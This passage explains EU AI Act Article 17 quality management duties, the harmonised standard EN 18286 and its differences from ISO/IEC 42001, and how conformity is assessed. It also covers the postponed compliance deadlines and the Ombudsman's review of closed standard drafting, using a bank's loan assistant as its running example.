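
The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the loan assistant would be high-risk if the bank operated in the EU. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, which here is the vendor. The bank is a deployer, with lighter duties, but it would be the provider if it had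 built the assistant itself.

### What Article 17 asks of a provider

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented quality management system with at least 13 elements. The last column of the table gives the matching clauses in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286.

| Point | What the provider needs | Draft clauses |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the Act, including how to handle changes to the system | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 |
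| (b) | Procedures for designing the system and checking the design | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| (c) | Procedures for development and quality control | 8.4 |
| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them | 8.4 |
| (e) | The technical specifications it will apply, including standards | 4.4 |
| (f) | Data management, from collection to retention | 8.5 |
| (g) | The risk management system that Article 9 requires | 8.1 |
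| (h) | Monitoring after the system is on the market | 9.4 |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 |
| (k) | Record keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) | Named responsibilities for managers and staff | 5.3.1–5.3.3 |

Much of Article 17 of the EU AI Act resembles ISO/IEC 42001, but a provider must include every element the article lists, even if its own risk assessment finds one unnecessary. A small company may implement the elements more simply, as long as it keeps the rigour and protection the Act requires. A bank that is a provider can meet Article 17 through its governance under EU financial law, except for the requirements on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

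### How the presumption of conformity works

Article 17 lists what a provider's quality management system must include but does not explain in detail how to meet each requirement. EU product law has left such details to standards since 1985. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards organisations write it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

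Following the standard remains voluntary. Suppose two vendors sell loan assistants, and only one follows a cited standard on testing. An authority that doubts that vendor's testing would need to show that the vendor departed from the standard or that its system breaches the Act anyway. The other vendor has to explain why its own method meets the Act. It could use its ISO/IEC 42001 records as evidence but would have to connect them to each legal requirement itself.

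The presumption can also end. An EU country or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The European Commission's revised request for AI standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system. The draft of EN 18286 nonetheless claims the presumption for Article 17. This mismatch may matter little in practice, because an authority would find it awkward to reject a standard that the Commission had cited for this purpose.

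### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The clearest explanation comes from *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". The brief gives its authors' views, not an official position, but the Commission's choices since then are consistent with it.

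According to the JRC, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a bank's AI assistant wrongly refuses 200 creditworthy applicants a year. The bank loses a little interest, but each applicant may lose a home. A bank that weighs risks mainly against its own objectives could accept this harm, but under the Act the low cost to the bank would not make it acceptable.

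This contrast is somewhat overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to assess the consequences for individuals and societies. But the organisation still sets its own criteria for accepting risks.

ISO/IEC 42001 is used to assess an organisation, while the Act regulates AI as a product, from the first idea until the system is out of use. The JRC wanted standards that cover all those stages and state clearly what a provider must do. It noted that documents containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but most of its detail on testing is in controls that an organisation can exclude and in guidance that it can replace.

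The JRC suggested that the new European standard refer to relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 while keeping its focus on the risks the AI Act addresses.

### Quality as compliance with the law

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public-comment draft of the new standard, defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", although the final wording may differ. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, the assistant would have quality if it met every legal requirement, even if loan officers found it slow and ugly. If it broke the Act's rules on data, it would lack quality even if it were fast and the officers loved it.

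The draft's requirements follow the system's life cycle. The vendor first determines the assistant's intended purpose, then turns the law into requirements that are complete, unambiguous, consistent and checkable. "Read at least 98% of payslip amounts correctly, including on poor scans" could meet those criteria, but "be robust" would not.

The vendor's test plans must cover the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. They must include numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting the results, and describe the test conditions in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the test. The vendor completes validation before releasing the assistant or any modification to it, even a minor one, and decides how often to repeat validation.

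After release, the vendor must be able to link each version to its documentation and trace the customers who received it. The vendor monitors the assistant until nobody uses it. If the vendor can't monitor it directly, it puts monitoring requirements for the bank in the instructions for use. The draft's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are 2 days for those involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

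The draft also lets a provider plan changes in advance, much as the FDA does for medical devices. The original assessment would cover changes within the plan. An unplanned change that affected compliance would be a "substantial modification" and would require a new assessment of the assistant.

The draft's provisions on consultation and environmental impact are weaker because they are only recommendations. Under the draft, a provider "should" consult people whose rights the system could affect, starting before design begins, but it could decide not to.

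### What the two annexes cover

The table in Annex D of the draft matches only the draft's main headings with those of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it pairs clause 8 of the draft, on designing, testing and documenting a product, with clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001, on carrying out the organisation's plans.

The table lists no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart to clause 9 of the draft, on operation and control. But a note in the draft describes part of that clause, on documenting nonconformities, as identical to clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. The table also omits the international standard's controls on monitoring and suppliers. A certified vendor could therefore reuse more of its work than the table suggests.

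A vendor could meet either ISO/IEC 42001 or the draft European standard without meeting the other. ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, but the draft has no clause requiring them and only lists audit results among the information that a management review should consider.

Annex ZA is more important legally, because it lists the parts of the Act for which the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity. In the draft, these are:

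- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation
- the first sentence of Article 17(1) and all 13 points under it
- Article 72, on monitoring after a system reaches the market

The annex marks Article 17(2), on adjusting the system to the provider's size, as "not covered". Point (g) of Article 17(1) requires the provider to use a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 does not supply one. The annex does not include Articles 9, 10 or 12 to 15, so a vendor can follow the whole standard without gaining a presumption that its assistant is accurate or robust.

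### From draft to Official Journal

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote the standard, EN 18286. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and revised the request in 2025. The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened in October 2025. Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that CEN and CENELEC announced measures on 30 October to speed up publication.

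They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes the published version as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, effective 14 October, and announced the citation on 19 October. Such a decision can include restrictions that remove the presumption of conformity for part of a standard, so a provider has to read the decision together with the final Annex ZA.

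The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, was available by May 2026. Two months later, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 is an ordinary voluntary standard, and conforming to it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Where testing comes in

The Act's requirements for the AI system itself are closer to the tests in AI Verify and the Starter Kits. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, so the bank would receive them even if the public did not. Article 9 requires the system to be tested against metrics and thresholds that suit its purpose and that the provider defined beforehand.

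The Act addresses unfairness mainly through Article 10, which requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and through the assessment of risks to fundamental rights. It does not require equal approval rates for men and women. However, a vendor with representative data could still produce an assistant with an unexplained gap in approvals, and would then have to deal with that gap as a risk to applicants.

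The JRC doubted that general standards could set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted the standards to set rules for choosing them, so that a provider could show that its choice was appropriate. EN 18286 requires a numerical limit, but two vendors with different limits on the approval gap can both satisfy that requirement, like Bank A and Bank B under ISO/IEC 42001. An authority could still challenge the more lenient limit under the Act, but this would be much easier if a standard explained how to derive a limit.

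The draft of EN 18286 lists the standards that should provide those rules:

| Subject | Standard | Articles of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | 10, through prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12–14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

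The prefix "pr" marks a draft. None of these drafts had been finished when CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the first completed standard, in July 2026. The EU therefore had a standard for managing tests before it had one for deciding which results were good enough. Further standards will cover methods for particular kinds of AI, such as systems that process language or images.

### Who assesses the system, and from when

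For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit assessment, hiring and education, the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the system complies with Articles 9 to 15, and that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that its product complies with EU law.

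Systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies, such as face recognition, are an exception. Their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements on the system itself. Otherwise, a notified body, an outside assessor like the one in the PIP case, must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. Applying EN 18286 alone does not allow a provider to self-assess, because the standard does not cover the requirements on the system itself.

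AI in a product that already has EU safety rules goes through that product's conformity assessment procedure. If a notified body must assess a medical device, it also checks whether the device's AI meets the AI Act.

The law sets requirements for the loan assistant, but the vendor judges whether the assistant meets them. ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves an outside auditor, but it does not cover the product. National authorities can later demand the vendor's documents and order it to correct or withdraw the assistant. This gives the vendor a reason to be honest, but the authorities may act only after applicants have been harmed.

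The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council postponed both in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before the first deadline, citing the late arrival of standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

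The amendment also removes one obstacle to testing for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends this permission to deployers, subject to the same safeguards. The bank could therefore check its own lending for ethnic bias without relying on the vendor's tests.

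### Divergence and cost

A separate European standard weakens the main commercial argument for adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because a vendor that sells in both Singapore and the EU now has two standards to follow. Trade rules favour international standards unless those standards are ineffective or inappropriate, and the JRC's analysis amounts to an argument for that exception.

Although EN 18286 is a separate standard, the draft adapts ISO/IEC 42001's text on leadership, policy, objectives and corrective action. It also allows a provider to extend an existing management system, such as one for medical devices, instead of building a second. The European work programme includes standards on logging and on evaluating language systems, developed jointly with ISO and the IEC. The EU can use the international text in these areas because its purpose is close enough to the Act's.

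The EU could have published ISO/IEC 42001 with additional European requirements, but companies would have faced much the same work as under a separate standard. The additions would have had to make many optional controls compulsory, replace the organisation's own risk criteria with legal ones and add duties for each product. This approach would still have made the differences from ISO/IEC 42001 easier to see, and it might have saved certified companies some work.

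Nobody seems to have measured the extra cost. A vendor seeking the presumption for all the main requirements would need EN 18286 and the six standards in the table above. The JRC warned that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be "highly counterproductive", but it also expected clear standards to reduce costs for small companies that would otherwise have to interpret the Act alone. Self-assessment saves the vendor of a loan assistant an auditor's fee. The delay has also been expensive, because companies had to prepare for the Act without knowing what the standards would contain.

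### Closed drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objects that private committees are writing rules with legal effect in closed meetings. In July 2025, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see which organisations the experts work for. It asked for public access to the experts' affiliations, the committees' minutes and working documents, and the names of consultants' clients.

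The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. Those rulings concern finished standards, and the group wanted the same openness for the drafting.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, consensus-based activity and said that it supervises the work but does not write the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they are involving small companies and civil society, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law.

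The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that more organisations concerned with fundamental rights were taking part than for other product laws, including the trade union confederation ETUC and the children's rights group 5Rights. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start and pressed for clear consumer protection requirements.

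The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of standards before citing them was meaningful. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and repeated her call for openness in a public statement on 27 November (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

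The finding addresses the charge that nobody supervises the committees, but leaves much of the complaint about secrecy unresolved. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it is hard for outsiders to check any claim about balance. It also cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing minutes, according to the European Ombudsman's questions to the Commission. Neither reason would obviously prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing how many experts work for AI companies, consultancies, universities and civil society groups. They could publish these numbers without naming anyone, and before they finish the standards on accuracy and bias, where the choice of rules will most affect people such as loan applicants.
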